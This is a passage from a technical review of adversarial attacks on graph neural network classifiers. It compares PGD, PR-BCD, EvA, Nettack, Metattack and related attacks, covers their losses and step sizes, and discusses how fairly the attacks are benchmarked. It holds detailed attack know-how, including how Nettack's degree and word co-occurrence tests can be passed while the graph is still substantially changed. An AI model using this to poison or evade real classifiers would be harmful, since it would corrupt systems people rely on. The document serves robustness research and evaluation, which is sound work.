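| Fixed | CE-min-max | 26.4% | 34.1% |
| Fixed | CW-min-max | 26.0% | 34.7% |
| Retrained | Meta-Self | 29.6% | 39.7% |
| Retrained | CE-min-max | 30.8% | 37.5% |
| Retrained | CW-min-max | 30.5% | 39.6% |

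On the fixed model for Cora, CE-PGD caused 98 additional errors per 1,000 test papers, compared with 70 for the greedy attack and 7 for DICE. The greedy attack is the fairest comparison because it is also designed for fixed weights. Meta-Self is designed for a model that will be retrained, so its lower score on a fixed model is unsurprising.

The results for retrained models are less clear. Min-max led on Cora with either loss, but Meta-Self led on Citeseer, by only 0.1 points over CW-min-max. Xu and colleagues warn that this evaluation is "not quite fair". The retrained weights come from the alternating algorithm and may be poor, which would raise the error rate regardless of which edges were flipped. The results include no clean-graph error for a model retrained in this way, so a reader cannot separate the effect of the flips from the effect of poor weights.

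Later work gives little reason to choose the min-max version. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) report that alternating optimisation is weaker than running an evasion attack and training the victim on the resulting graph. They instead recommend Meta-PGD, which keeps Xu and colleagues' relaxation but takes its gradients through the training process. In their tests, Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack, the family of attacks that includes Meta-Self, though not in every case. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) applies the same principle to larger graphs.

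An experimenter who reuses evasion flips for poisoning should test them with more than one random seed. Against one defended model, Mujkanovic and colleagues found flips that worked only if the victim trained with the same seed as the model used to compute them. They largely removed this dependence by training several models with different seeds and picking one at random for each PGD step.

### The gap between fractions and flips

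PGD solves the relaxed problem, and its solution can be better than any real graph allows. In the five-node graph, suppose the attacker may flip only t's four possible edges, has a budget of 1 and uses t's raw margin as the loss. With the clean-graph gradients worked out earlier, one step of size 1 gives 0.93 for each of the two additions and 0.014 for each of the two deletions. The projection turns these values into (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and further steps leave them unchanged.

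The margin of t is 0.561 with two half-edges and 0.640 with one whole new edge, and no other single flip of t's edges gives a lower margin than 0.640. Two half-edges reduce the margin more because it falls fastest when an edge's weight is small, the same curvature that made the gradient overestimate additions. An attacker cannot add half a citation, so the difference of 0.079 disappears when PGD samples whole flips.

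Here the gap is harmless, because the two edges are equally good and half of all draws contain exactly one of them. It can be harmful when the fractional solution relies on many pairs whose effects depend on each other. The 2025 attack paper *EvA* gives examples in which two flips each move the loss one way when made alone but the opposite way when made together. A gradient describes the effect of changing one entry at a time, so it does not capture this interaction.

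A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that PGD has found a good attack. Xu and colleagues plotted the loss over 200 steps and saw it converge, but such a curve shows the loss on the fractional graph, before discrete edges are drawn. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the relaxation error, which can be done by comparing the loss just before and just after the draw.

### Loss and step size

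The choice of loss can matter more than the choice of algorithm. With CE, the gradient with respect to a node's true-class score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the true class. A correctly classified node with p = 0.9 therefore gets a gradient of magnitude 0.1, while a misclassified node with p = 0.1 gets 0.9, although the attacker has nothing left to gain from it. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023) points out that the problem grows during an attack, because each success adds another low-confidence node on which the attack spends budget. It reweights the gradients so that every node counts equally.

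Geisler and colleagues observed this waste. In some attacks on a one-layer GCN, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its original level, while the cross-entropy, which the attack was maximizing, kept rising.

CW with κ = 0 avoids wasting budget on misclassified nodes, but a given reduction in the margin changes the loss equally for a fragile node and a very secure one, so the attack can use flips on nodes that never change class. The loss can also cause oscillation when combined with the projection. Once the model misclassifies a node, the gradient for the responsible flips drops to zero, but the projection keeps subtracting μ from them until the model classifies the node correctly again and the cycle restarts. Geisler and colleagues saw accuracy oscillate in this way.

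They proposed two alternatives. Masked cross-entropy (MCE) averages CE over only the nodes that the model still classifies correctly. The tanh margin applies the tanh function to the raw-score margin. Its slope is 1 at a margin of 0, 0.42 at ±1, and 0.07 at ±2, so the attack concentrates on nodes close to the decision boundary. The slope just below zero also keeps misclassified nodes from being classified correctly again.

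The table shows the accuracy of a GCN on Cora ML, a variant of Cora, after edge flips numbering 10 per cent of the graph's edges. The GCN's accuracy on the clean graph was 82.7 per cent.

| Loss | Greedy gradient attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| CW | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| MCE | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Switching PGD from CE to the tanh margin increased the damage from 10.7 to 16.5 percentage points. MCE, the best loss for the greedy attack, did not help PGD, which Geisler and colleagues attribute partly to the same oscillation that affects CW. PGD beat the greedy attack only with CE. Its lead in the 2019 experiment may therefore be partly due to the loss, and the ranking of attacks can change if each uses a different loss or all use CE.

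Mujkanovic and colleagues judged PGD more favourably. Across a GCN and seven defended models, it was almost always the strongest global evasion attack. However, they used the version of FGA that needs less compute and chooses all its edge flips from a single gradient, which makes it a weaker attack to compare with PGD.

With very large steps, PGD also behaves much like a greedy attack, because it selects the top-ranked flips immediately. Suppose two pairs have useful gradients of 0.5 and 0.4 and the budget is 1. Starting from zeros, a step of size 1 gives (0.5, 0.4), which is within the budget and keeps both flips possible. A step of size 10 gives (5, 4), which the projection turns into (1, 0).

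A suitable step size depends on the scale of the loss. Averaging the loss over 1,000 nodes instead of summing it makes every gradient 1,000 times smaller, so Xu and colleagues' 200/√t may be far too large or too small in another implementation. Geisler and colleagues multiply a base step size by the budget so that one setting works for several budgets. Mujkanovic and colleagues advise tuning the step size and the number of steps, and found that clipping large gradients sometimes stabilises the search.

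One run of a greedy attack also covers every smaller budget, since its first five edge flips, for example, are its answer for a budget of five. PGD needs a separate run for each budget, however it is tuned.

### PR-BCD: optimising random blocks

PGD stores a variable and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes.

| Graph | Nodes | Variables |
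|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 3.7 million |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 194 million |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 14.3 billion |

The last of these is a citation graph that many researchers use as a larger benchmark. In Ngo and colleagues' tests, PGD did not finish on it within their 120-hour limit.

Almost all of these variables end at zero, because the final attack uses only Δ flips. Geisler and colleagues exploit this in projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a small random selection of pairs at a time:

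1. Draw a block of b pairs at random, with b larger than the budget, and set their entries to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these entries alone and project them onto the budget, as in PGD.
3. Keep the pairs with weight and replace those at zero with new random pairs. If more than half of the block has weight, drop the weakest so that half of the block is new.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and continue with a shrinking step size.
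5. Return to the round with the best loss and draw whole flips from it.

If the block contains every node pair and the replacement step is left out, the method becomes ordinary PGD. The block method's memory use, beyond what the GNN itself needs, grows with the block size b instead of the number of node pairs.

The drawback is that PR-BCD never examines most of the possible flips on a large graph. With a block of ten million pairs and 50 rounds of replacement, it covers less than 4 per cent of the pairs in ogbn-arxiv. An attack can still work well without the best flips if it finds enough harmful ones. On Cora ML, with the tanh margin and a budget of 10 per cent of the edges, PR-BCD lowered the GCN's accuracy to 64.5 per cent, compared with 66.2 per cent for full PGD. Geisler and colleagues found that block size mattered little on small graphs and more on large ones, where additional rounds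 could make up for a small block.

Random blocks solve the memory problem but keep the relaxation, and *EvA* provides evidence that the relaxation weakens the attack. EvA is a genetic algorithm that maintains a population of possible flip sets, recombines and randomly alters the best ones, and scores each by the model's accuracy on the resulting graph. It therefore needs no gradient or fractional edges. On average it lowered accuracy by about 11 per cent more than the best previous attack. On a graph of Amazon computer products, with a budget of 1 per cent, accuracy fell to 72.9 per cent under EvA and 77.3 per cent under PR-BCD. With a budget of 10 per cent the difference was smaller, and accuracy fell to 60.1 and 62.0 per cent respectively.

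PR-BCD still trailed EvA when given more computation. *EvA* reports that increasing PR-BCD's block from 500 to 4 million pairs on Pubmed brought no noticeable improvement, and neither did separately giving it more steps. Splitting the test nodes into groups and attacking them one after another did help PR-BCD on ogbn-arxiv, though EvA stayed ahead.

The results for single targets fit the explanation that gradients miss interactions between flips. PR-BCD did better than EvA with a budget of one flip, when there are no interactions to miss, and worse with two or more. With up to ten flips per target on Cora ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on 2. EvA does this by running the model on every candidate in every generation, so it needs far more queries than an attacker may have in practice.

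## Nettack

PGD makes the choice of edges manageable by allowing fractional flips, whereas Nettack keeps the flips whole and simplifies the model. Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack for an attacker who wants one chosen node misclassified, cannot see the victim model and expects its owner to retrain it on the altered graph.

This attacker cannot retrain a model for every candidate flip, so Nettack trains a single surrogate on the clean graph and keeps its weights fixed:

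1. Train a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. The raw class scores of the target t are then the row for t in Â²XW.
2. List the flips the attacker may make, and drop those that fail either of two tests for noticeable changes, described below.
3. For every remaining edge, calculate the margin that t would have on the surrogate if that edge were flipped. Do the same for the features.
4. Make the flip, edge or feature, that gives the lowest margin.
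5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then train the victim on the result.

The square in Â²XW is easy to omit when reimplementing the attack. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, restate Nettack's loss with only one Â, which would limit the loss to t and its immediate neighbours.

The margins in step 3 are exact only for the surrogate. The victim may have a ReLU or a different architecture, and retraining will change its weights. Exact scoring therefore avoids the gradient's poor estimate of a whole flip, but not the errors caused by these differences between the surrogate and the victim.

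### Why exact scoring is affordable

While the attacker compares edges, X and W stay constant, so XW gives every node a fixed score for each class. The scores of t are weighted sums of these, and an edge flip changes only the weights. The weight of node v in the sum for t is

[Â²]ₜᵥ = 1/√((dₜ + 1)(dᵥ + 1)) · Σₖ 1/(dₖ + 1),

where k runs over the middle nodes of all two-step paths from t to v, and a self-loop counts as a step. If v is more than two steps away, there is no such path and the weight is zero.

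In the five-node graph, t starts with a weight of 0.444 on itself and 0.340 on each of its class-A neighbours, a and b. Adding the edge t–x raises the degree of t, which lowers these weights to 0.396 and 0.265. It also gives the class-B nodes x and y weights of 0.168 and 0.118. The true new margin is 0.396 + 0.265 + 0.265 − 0.168 − 0.118 = 0.640, which is far from the gradient's estimate.

A flip changes the degrees of only two nodes and the paths that use one edge. Zügner and colleagues derive an update formula that corrects each weight in a fixed number of operations, however large the graph is. Scoring one candidate edge then takes work proportional to h, the number of nodes within two steps of the target, and the whole attack takes time of the order of

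Δ · M · (N · h + D),

where M is the number of attacker nodes, N the number of nodes and D the number of features. In a direct attack M is 1.

The reduction in computation depends on h being small. It usually is in a sparse citation graph, but in a dense graph two steps can reach a large share of all nodes, and the number of operations in a direct attack then approaches the square of N. The attack can also increase h as it runs, since adding an edge to a well-connected node brings all that node's neighbours within reach.

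### Features, where the gradient is already exact

Feature flips need no such machinery. For a fixed rival class, the surrogate's margin is linear in the features, so switching on word i at node u lowers the margin of t by exactly

[Â²]ₜᵤ · (W for word i and the rival class − W for word i and the true class).

The effect of switching on a word at node u is the product of u's influence on the target and how strongly the word favors the rival class. Switching a word off has the opposite effect. Nettack calculates this product for every allowed feature and, among absent words with a positive product and present words with a negative one, picks the word whose product is largest in absolute value.

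The rival class is the one with the second-highest score before the flip. If the flip lifts a third class above it, the margin falls further than the formula predicts, so Nettack can underestimate the effect of a feature flip but never overestimate it.

A gradient attack on the same surrogate, with the same features allowed, would therefore choose the same feature flips, so any advantage of Nettack's scoring over such an attack must come from edge flips. But when Ngo and colleagues restricted five attacks to changing features on citation graphs, Nettack had the best average rank, 1.52, followed by FGA at 2.56. Exact scoring can't explain that lead, so the possible causes are differences in the surrogates, the tests on allowed changes or the implementations.

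In the original experiments, flipping edges also lowered the target's margin on the Cora-ML surrogate faster than flipping features did. Combining the two worked best and needed about three flips on average to get a target misclassified.

### Two tests for unnoticeable changes

Zügner and colleagues argue that a budget alone may be too weak a limit, since a large budget would permit graphs that look nothing like the original. They add one test for edges and one for features.

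The edge test compares the degree distributions of the clean and altered graphs. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree d roughly follows a power law, falling as d to the power −α. The test fits α separately to the degrees in the clean graph, to those in the altered graph, and to both lists pooled. The statistic Λ is twice the log-likelihood gained by using two separate exponents instead of the pooled one, and Nettack allows a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004. The test excludes nodes below a minimum degree. The log-likelihood printed in the paper has a plus sign before its last term where a power law has a minus, so anyone reimplementing the test should state which sign they use.

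The test is much looser than its threshold of 0.004 suggests, because the altered graph keeps the clean graph's degrees with only a few entries raised or lowered, so Λ starts at zero. If two lists of degrees were drawn independently from the same power law, Λ would exceed 0.004 in 95 per cent of cases, whereas a conventional test at the 5 per cent level would reject only above 3.84. Zügner and colleagues chose the low value on purpose, reasoning that a suspicious inspector would rather raise false alarms than miss an attack.

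The test also doesn't check which nodes an edge joins. Suppose the attacker deletes t–a and adds t–x, where x had one neighbour fewer than a. Then a and x swap degrees and t keeps its own, so the list of degrees is unchanged and Λ is exactly zero, even if x is a paper on an unrelated subject. The test forbids only flips that together shift the overall degree distribution, such as a long run of additions.

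Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, exploited this kind of weakness systematically. They used PGD to generate four times as many candidate edges on Cora as the budget allowed, then chose those that affected a given test least. Across four tests, including the degree test, the noticeability scores fell by 64 to 100 per cent, while the attack's effectiveness fell by at most two percentage points. Against the degree test, the attack became slightly stronger. At the conventional 5 per cent significance level, none of the tests detected the attack until the attacker had changed more than a tenth of the edges.

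Nettack's own threshold is far lower than that, but large perturbations can pass it as well. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which still uses the test, reports that its method for hiding a group of nodes is unnoticeable by this standard at budgets of up to 15 per cent.

The feature test is based on which words occur together. Removing a word always passes because it creates no new combination. Adding a word is tested with a one-step random walk, which starts at a random word in the paper and moves to a random word that has appeared alongside it in some paper. The new word passes if the probability of reaching it is more than half the highest probability any word could have.

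Suppose a paper contains two words, one specialised and one common. The specialised word has appeared with 10 other words, and the common one with 100. A new word that has appeared with both would have a probability of ½ × (1/10 + 1/100) = 0.055, so the threshold is half that, 0.0275. A word that has appeared only with the specialised word scores 0.05 and passes, while one that has appeared only with the common word scores 0.005 and fails. The test is meant to reject the second word because almost any word has appeared with a common one.

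For Cora-ML papers on neural networks, the words Nettack flipped most often under the test included "probabilistic", "probability" and "bayesian", each of which occurred in at least 20 papers of that class. Without the test, they included "efforts", "averages" and "david", which occurred in two or fewer. Still, the test compares each new word only with the paper's original words, so it can allow two added words that have never appeared together.

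Zügner and colleagues found that the tests did not hinder the attack, so passing them is weak evidence that people would overlook the changes. Nettack's edges have regularities that neither test checks for. *DeepInsight* (2021) found that on sparse citation graphs Nettack tends to join the target to nodes with few neighbours, and on the denser Polblogs graph it tends to increase the number of neighbours the target shares with other nodes.

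The weight formula explains the first pattern. If t gains a neighbour with no other edges, that neighbour gets a weight of 0.265 in t's margin, compared with 0.051 for one with nine other edges. The well-connected node's neighbours also gain some influence over t, so there are exceptions. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the journal version of the Nettack paper, analyses such patterns as a first step towards detecting attacks.

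### A greedy run on five nodes

In a direct attack on t, the attacker can flip only four edges, so the whole run fits in one table, which shows the margin t would have after each possible flip. The example leaves features unchanged and skips both tests, since a power law fitted to five nodes would be meaningless.

| Step | Add t–x | Add t–y | Delete t–a | Delete t–b | Nettack's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
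| 1 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Add t–x |
| 2 | made | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.371 | Add t–y |
| 3 | made | made | 0.090 | 0.090 | Delete t–a |
| 4 | made | made | made | −0.333 | Delete t–b |

The margin starts at 1.125 and falls below zero at the fourth flip. By then the attacker has replaced the entire neighbourhood of t.

At the second step, adding t–y and deleting t–a are almost equally good, and Nettack adds t–y because it scores better by 0.002. This choice makes the attack one flip longer than necessary. Adding t–x, deleting t–a and then deleting t–b would bring the margin to −0.090, which misclassifies t in three flips. Every score in the table is exact, but Nettack misses this shortest attack because its greedy search rates each flip by its immediate effect and ignores how it changes the effect of later flips.

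The Nettack code in GreatX, a software toolkit for attacks on graphs, includes a filter for singletons (nodes without edges). Nodes a and b are connected only to t, so such a filter would forbid both deletions. The attack would instead stop at 0.369 after two additions, with t still correctly classified.

### The 2018 experiment

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on the largest connected component of three graphs: Cora-ML (2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges), Citeseer (2,110 and 3,757) and Polblogs (1,222 and 16,714). They labelled 20 per cent of the nodes, half for training and half for deciding when to stop training, and left the other 80 per cent unlabelled. They repeated the experiment on five random splits, with 40 target nodes in each. The budget was the target's degree plus two, because nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack.

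The experiment tested three victim models, each retrained on the altered graph: a GCN, a Column Network (CLN), which also draws on neighbouring nodes, and DeepWalk. The random baseline joins the target to random nodes of other classes. It needs class labels but no model, and Zügner and colleagues call it "Inter-class Random" on their conference poster. In the last column, Nettack could act only through five random neighbours of the target. The figures are the percentage of targets that the victim model still classified correctly.

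| Graph | Victim | Clean | Nettack | FGSM | Random | Nettack via neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 90 | 1 | 3 | 61 | 67 |
| Cora-ML | CLN | 82 | 17 | 18 | 52 | 68 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 84 | 2 | 10 | 46 | 59 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 88 | 2 | 7 | 60 | 62 |
| Citeseer | CLN | 71 | 20 | 23 | 52 | 54 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 76 | 1 | 5 | 38 | 48 |
| Polblogs | GCN | 93 | 6 | 41 | 36 | 86 |
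| Polblogs | CLN | 63 | 47 | 55 | 56 | 62 |
| Polblogs | DeepWalk | 92 | 6 | 37 | 30 | 91 |

This report takes the clean accuracies for CLN and DeepWalk from the poster. The paper prints them swapped, which would mean DeepWalk's accuracy on Polblogs rose from 63 to 91 per cent under attack. DeepWalk's clean accuracy on Cora-ML is therefore probably 84 per cent, not the 82 per cent in the paper.

Direct Nettack made the GCN misclassify almost every target, whether the GCN was retrained or kept its weights fixed, even though the attack chose its flips using a simpler model with different weights. The budget helps to explain this. It allows as many flips as the target has neighbours, plus two, so a direct attacker can delete every existing edge and add two new ones, as happened to t in the five-node graph.

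The evidence that Nettack beats gradient attacks is weaker than it looks from the table. Each figure comes from 200 targets, so the gap between 1 and 3 per cent on Cora-ML is about four nodes, and Ngo and colleagues point out that the paper reports no standard deviations. The gap on Polblogs is large, but FGSM did worse than random edges on that dataset, which suggests that something was wrong with the baseline. Chen and colleagues' FGA succeeded for 85.7 per cent of its Polblogs targets with at most 20 flips, while the Nettack experiment would have allowed about 29 for the average blog. The two studies chose their targets differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a better gradient attack would probably have narrowed the gap. An experimenter could isolate the value of exact scoring by running FGA on Nettack's linear surrogate with the same number of allowed flips.

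### Other victims, neighbours and partial knowledge

Nettack's flips transferred well to DeepWalk, which uses neither graph convolutions nor features, presumably because any method that relies on edges does worse when a node's edges lead to the wrong class. They transferred less well to CLN. On Polblogs, the share of targets CLN classified correctly fell only from 63 to 47 per cent, and random edges alone caused a drop nearly half as large.

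Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, found a clearer limit on how well Nettack works against models other than a GCN. They compared it with their own attack, which was planned on a method that spreads reputation scores along edges to find, for example, fraudulent accounts. Nettack was stronger against a GCN. Their attack was stronger against DeepWalk and two similar methods, and much stronger against methods that spread reputation scores. An attack planned on a linearised GCN thus has an advantage when the victim is a GCN, and a comparison that uses only that victim will overstate the attack's general strength.

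Attacks through neighbours were much weaker. On Cora-ML, the GCN still classified 67 per cent of the targets correctly, slightly more than when random edges were attached directly to the target. In the five-node graph, the best single flip for an attacker who controls only a is to add a–x (or the equivalent a–y). This lowers the margin of t to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for a direct flip. Even adding all three edges that a lacks lowers the margin only to 0.668, because the wrong-class signal has to pass through a, which has limited weight in the prediction for t. On Polblogs, a target has about 27 neighbours on average, so five of them carry little weight, and the attack reduced the share of targets the GCN classified correctly only from 93 to 86 per cent.

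Nettack normally assumes that the attacker knows the whole graph, all features and the training labels. To test it with less knowledge, Zügner and colleagues gave it only a subgraph of Cora-ML, which they grew outwards from the target's neighbours to a set size. They trained the surrogate on that subgraph alone, then copied the flips to the full graph and trained a GCN on it. A direct attack was still effective when the attacker saw 10 per cent of the graph, although it needed more flips than with full knowledge. An attack through neighbours needed about 75 per cent of the graph to be effective.

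### How Nettack differs from PGD

| | Nettack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Lowest margin for one target | Lowest attack loss summed over all nodes |
| Changes | Edges and features that pass two tests | Edges within the budget |
| Search | Whole flips, one at a time | Fractions for all pairs at once, then random draws |
| Model | A linear surrogate trained by the attacker | The victim's weights, or weights retrained during the attack |

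Some of these differences come only from how the attacks are usually run. An attacker can confine PGD to one target's edges, as Xu and colleagues note, and can compute its gradients on a surrogate. Nettack can run without feature flips. The two attacks would still search differently, and that difference can favour either one.

PGD has the advantage over Nettack when the effect of one flip depends on the others. Suppose PGD attacks t in the five-node graph through the same four edges, with a budget of three and the raw margin as its loss. With small steps, it first puts weight on the two additions, then shifts some of it to the deletions as they become more valuable. It settles on a weight of 1 for each deletion and 0.5 for each addition. Half of all draws from these weights contain exactly one addition, which gives a margin of −0.090 and misclassifies t. With the same budget, Nettack stops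 at a margin of 0.090, and t stays correctly classified.

With a budget of one edge flip, Nettack tries every allowed flip and takes the best, so no other attack restricted to the same flips can beat it on its own surrogate. Another attack can still do better against the victim model. In Ngo and colleagues' tests on Citeseer, with one edge flip per target and no retraining, PR-BCD made a GCN misclassify 34.5 per cent of the targets and Nettack 28.1 per cent. If both attacks could choose from the same flips, a better search cannot explain that gap. The surrogate is the more likely cause, because PR-BCD chose its flips using an ordinary GCN, which resembles the victim more closely than Nettack's linear surrogate does.

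## Choosing the set of attacks and giving them equal terms

Nettack is still the most common baseline, but few researchers run it alongside both PGD and a gradient attack such as FGA. The table counts the attacks in ten papers from 2025 and 2026 on attacking node classifiers. Only Ngo and colleagues ran all three.

| Attack | Papers, out of ten | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 8 | Targeted |
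| Metattack | 7 | Global |
| PGD | 5 | Global |
| DICE | 4 | Global |
| Random edge changes | 4 | Either |
| PR-BCD | 3 | Either |
| SGA | 3 | Targeted |
| FGA | 2 | Targeted |
| GOttack | 1 | Targeted |

Nettack and Metattack are clearly the most common attacks in the ten papers, but ten is too few to rank the less common ones. Much of the variation in which attacks are used comes from each paper's aim. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes new targeted attacks and compares them with Nettack, FGA and SGA. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) proposes a global poisoning attack and leaves out Nettack. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) also leaves out Nettack and uses Metattack, PGD, DICE and random changes.

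Papers on defences or new kinds of model tend to use both targeted and global attacks. *RGDM* (2026), a defence paper, uses Metattack, PGD and Nettack, and *Less is More* (2025) adds PR-BCD and random edges to those three. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* uses three targeted attacks, including Nettack and SGA, and three global ones, including Metattack and DICE. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) uses Nettack and PR-BCD for single targets, and DICE, random edges and Xu and colleagues' min-max attack for whole graphs. Two papers use only Nettack and Metattack: *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) and *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence*,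 a study by Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues of methods for explaining predictions.

Comparisons tend to leave out Nettack when the task is not node classification. For link prediction, where the model predicts missing edges, *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) compares its attack with PGD, DICE, four newer methods and a control that randomly rewires the graph. In federated learning, where several parties train a model without pooling their data, *VGFL-SA* (2025) uses PGD, min-max, Metattack, DICE and an attack designed for that setting. For classifying whole graphs, the diffusion paper replaces Nettack with GradArgmax and an attack on influential subgraphs. PGD is probably easier to adapt because it needs only a loss with a gradient, whereas Nettack's fast scoring formula applies to one node's margin in a two-layer linear GCN.

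An attack's name is not a reliable guide to what the experimenter ran. DICE uses class labels and no gradients, but *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* describes a version that adjusts its changes using the gradient of the model's loss. In *Less is More*, PGD alters features as well as edges. *VGFL-SA* calls PGD a poisoning attack and min-max an evasion attack, which reverses Xu and colleagues' definitions. Some of these may be errors in the description rather than the code, but a reader cannot tell which.

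### Controls and additional attacks

Random edge changes serve as a control that measures how much damage comes from disturbing the graph at all. They can do harm themselves. Cora has seven classes, so most random new neighbours belong to a different class from the target. Some versions of the control only add edges and others also delete them. On a sparse graph, flipping a uniformly random pair of nodes almost always adds an edge, because few pairs have an edge to delete (about one in 700 on Cora). When the other attacks are targeted, the control should choose among pairs that include the target, since a random flip elsewhere in the graph would rarely affect the target.

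DICE rewires edges by class alone, so comparing an attack with it shows whether the attack has found anything beyond the general rule that links between classes mislead a GCN. The experimenter must decide whether to give DICE the true labels of the test nodes, which a gray-box attacker would not have, or a model's predictions. DICE may be a poor control on heterophilic graphs, because most of their edges already join different classes. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* leaves out DICE and GradArgmax on the grounds that FGA and SGA already outperform them. That is a good reason to drop DICE as a competitor, but it is still useful as a control because it is simple.

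L1D-RND is a stronger random control for single targets, introduced by Ngo and colleagues. It uses no labels, gradients or surrogate model:

1. Decide at random, with equal chances, whether to add or delete an edge.
2. To add an edge, draw a random sample of the nodes that are not neighbours of the target. Join the target to the node in the sample with the highest degree.
3. To delete an edge, draw a random sample of the target's neighbours, leaving out any that the attack itself added. Delete the edge to the neighbour with the highest influence score.
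4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The influence score is the L1 norm, or sum of absolute values, of the features of the neighbour and its own neighbours. For binary word features, it is the number of words present across those papers. The sampling stops the attack from choosing the best-connected node in the whole graph every time. The printed procedure does not exclude the target from its own list of possible new neighbours, and a target with few edges can run out of neighbours to delete. A reimplementation needs a rule for each case.

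L1D-RND did more damage than plain random changes in 84 per cent of the settings that Ngo and colleagues tested. Versions that only add or only delete edges also consistently beat plain random changes, and the version that only adds edges was often the strongest. L1D-RND is therefore not a neutral control, and a comparison should also include plain random changes. Its preference for well-connected nodes may also make it more effective against some victim models than others. A GCN's degree normalisation reduces the weight of a neighbour with many edges, whereas a model that simply sums neighbours' features does not.

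Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann's 2019 paper, is the usual choice for global poisoning. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting that the attacker tunes to make training go wrong. At each step the attacker trains a surrogate on the current graph, calculates how each possible flip would change the attack loss after training, and makes the most promising flip. By the chain rule, the gradient has two parts:

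dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂W) · (dW/dA).

The term ∂L/∂A is the effect of a flip when the weights stay fixed, and FGA and PGD use only this term. The product adds the flip's effect on the trained weights. Including it takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to retrain the surrogate for every flip.

Metattack has several variants, so a paper should name the one it used. Peng and Xu explain that Meta-Train maximises the loss on the labelled nodes, whereas Meta-Self uses labels that a surrogate predicts for the unlabelled nodes. *RGDM* uses Meta-Self because it considers that variant the most destructive. Peng and Xu object that Meta-Self predicts these labels only once, on the clean graph, so it keeps the surrogate's mistakes and the labels go out of date as the graph changes. Their attack updates the predictions after every flip.

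SGA, the simplified gradient-based attack, is meant for single targets in large graphs. It works on a small subgraph around the target, so its memory use does not grow with the number of node pairs. It uses SGC, a linear GCN, as its surrogate. In Ngo and colleagues' tests, SGA ran on ogbn-arxiv, where FGA and PGD ran out of memory. PR-BCD is the other practical choice at that size, and it can also be used as a global attack.

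GOttack shortens the list of flips that Nettack would score. It sorts nodes by orbit, which is a node's position in small patterns of connected nodes, such as the end of a chain of five. It then uses a surrogate to score only the edges that would join the target to nodes in selected outer positions. This makes it a useful test of whether the shape of the graph alone can identify good candidates. GOttack is less established than the other attacks here. Four of the five researchers behind the 2026 benchmark also developed it, so its inclusion there is weak evidence that it has become a standard baseline.

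### Why the published settings do not match

PGD's published budget is 5 per cent of the edges in the whole graph, while Nettack's is set for each target node, at the node's degree plus two. On a version of Cora with 5,069 edges, PGD may make 253 flips in total. Nodes in that graph have 3.7 neighbours on average, so Nettack may make about six flips per target on average.

Attacking 1,000 test nodes separately with Nettack would take about 5,700 flips in total, more than the graph has edges, although each attack uses its own copy of the graph. PGD has 253 flips for all 1,000 nodes. One of its flips can affect several test nodes, but its budget is still much smaller. The published misclassification rates, 28 per cent for PGD on Cora and 99 per cent for Nettack on Cora-ML, therefore do not show which attack searches better.

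### Matching the aim and the surrogate

The simplest solution is to give every attack in a table the same aim. To turn PGD into a targeted attack, the experimenter must both replace the loss summed over all nodes with the target's own loss and keep variables only for node pairs that include the target. If the loss still covered every node, PGD might change the target's edges in ways that raise the neighbours' loss instead of the target's.

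Xu and colleagues describe the restriction on edges, but their printed condition sets row i of S to zero for every node i that is not a target. Because S is symmetric, this also excludes every pair that joins a target to a non-target, so with a single target the attacker could not flip any edge. The condition should be Sᵤᵥ = 0 unless u or v is a target.

Converting a targeted attack into a global one is less satisfactory. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* adapts a method from Zügner and Günnemann that picks a test node at random and attacks it with Nettack. Nettack chooses each flip for its effect on that one node, whereas a global attack can look for flips that harm many. A poor result may therefore reflect the conversion more than Nettack. Two separate tables are fairer. The targeted table would contain random changes, L1D-RND, FGA, restricted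 PGD and Nettack, and the global table would contain random changes, DICE, PGD and Metattack.

The attacks also need the same access to the victim model. If PGD uses the victim's weights and Nettack uses only a surrogate, a difference in their scores could come from either the search method or the access. In their main comparison, Ngo and colleagues gave no attack access to the victim and used a GCN as the surrogate for every attack except SGA, which used SGC. The surrogates still aren't identical, because Nettack's scoring formula requires a linear model and so cannot include a GCN's ReLU, whereas FGA and PGD can.

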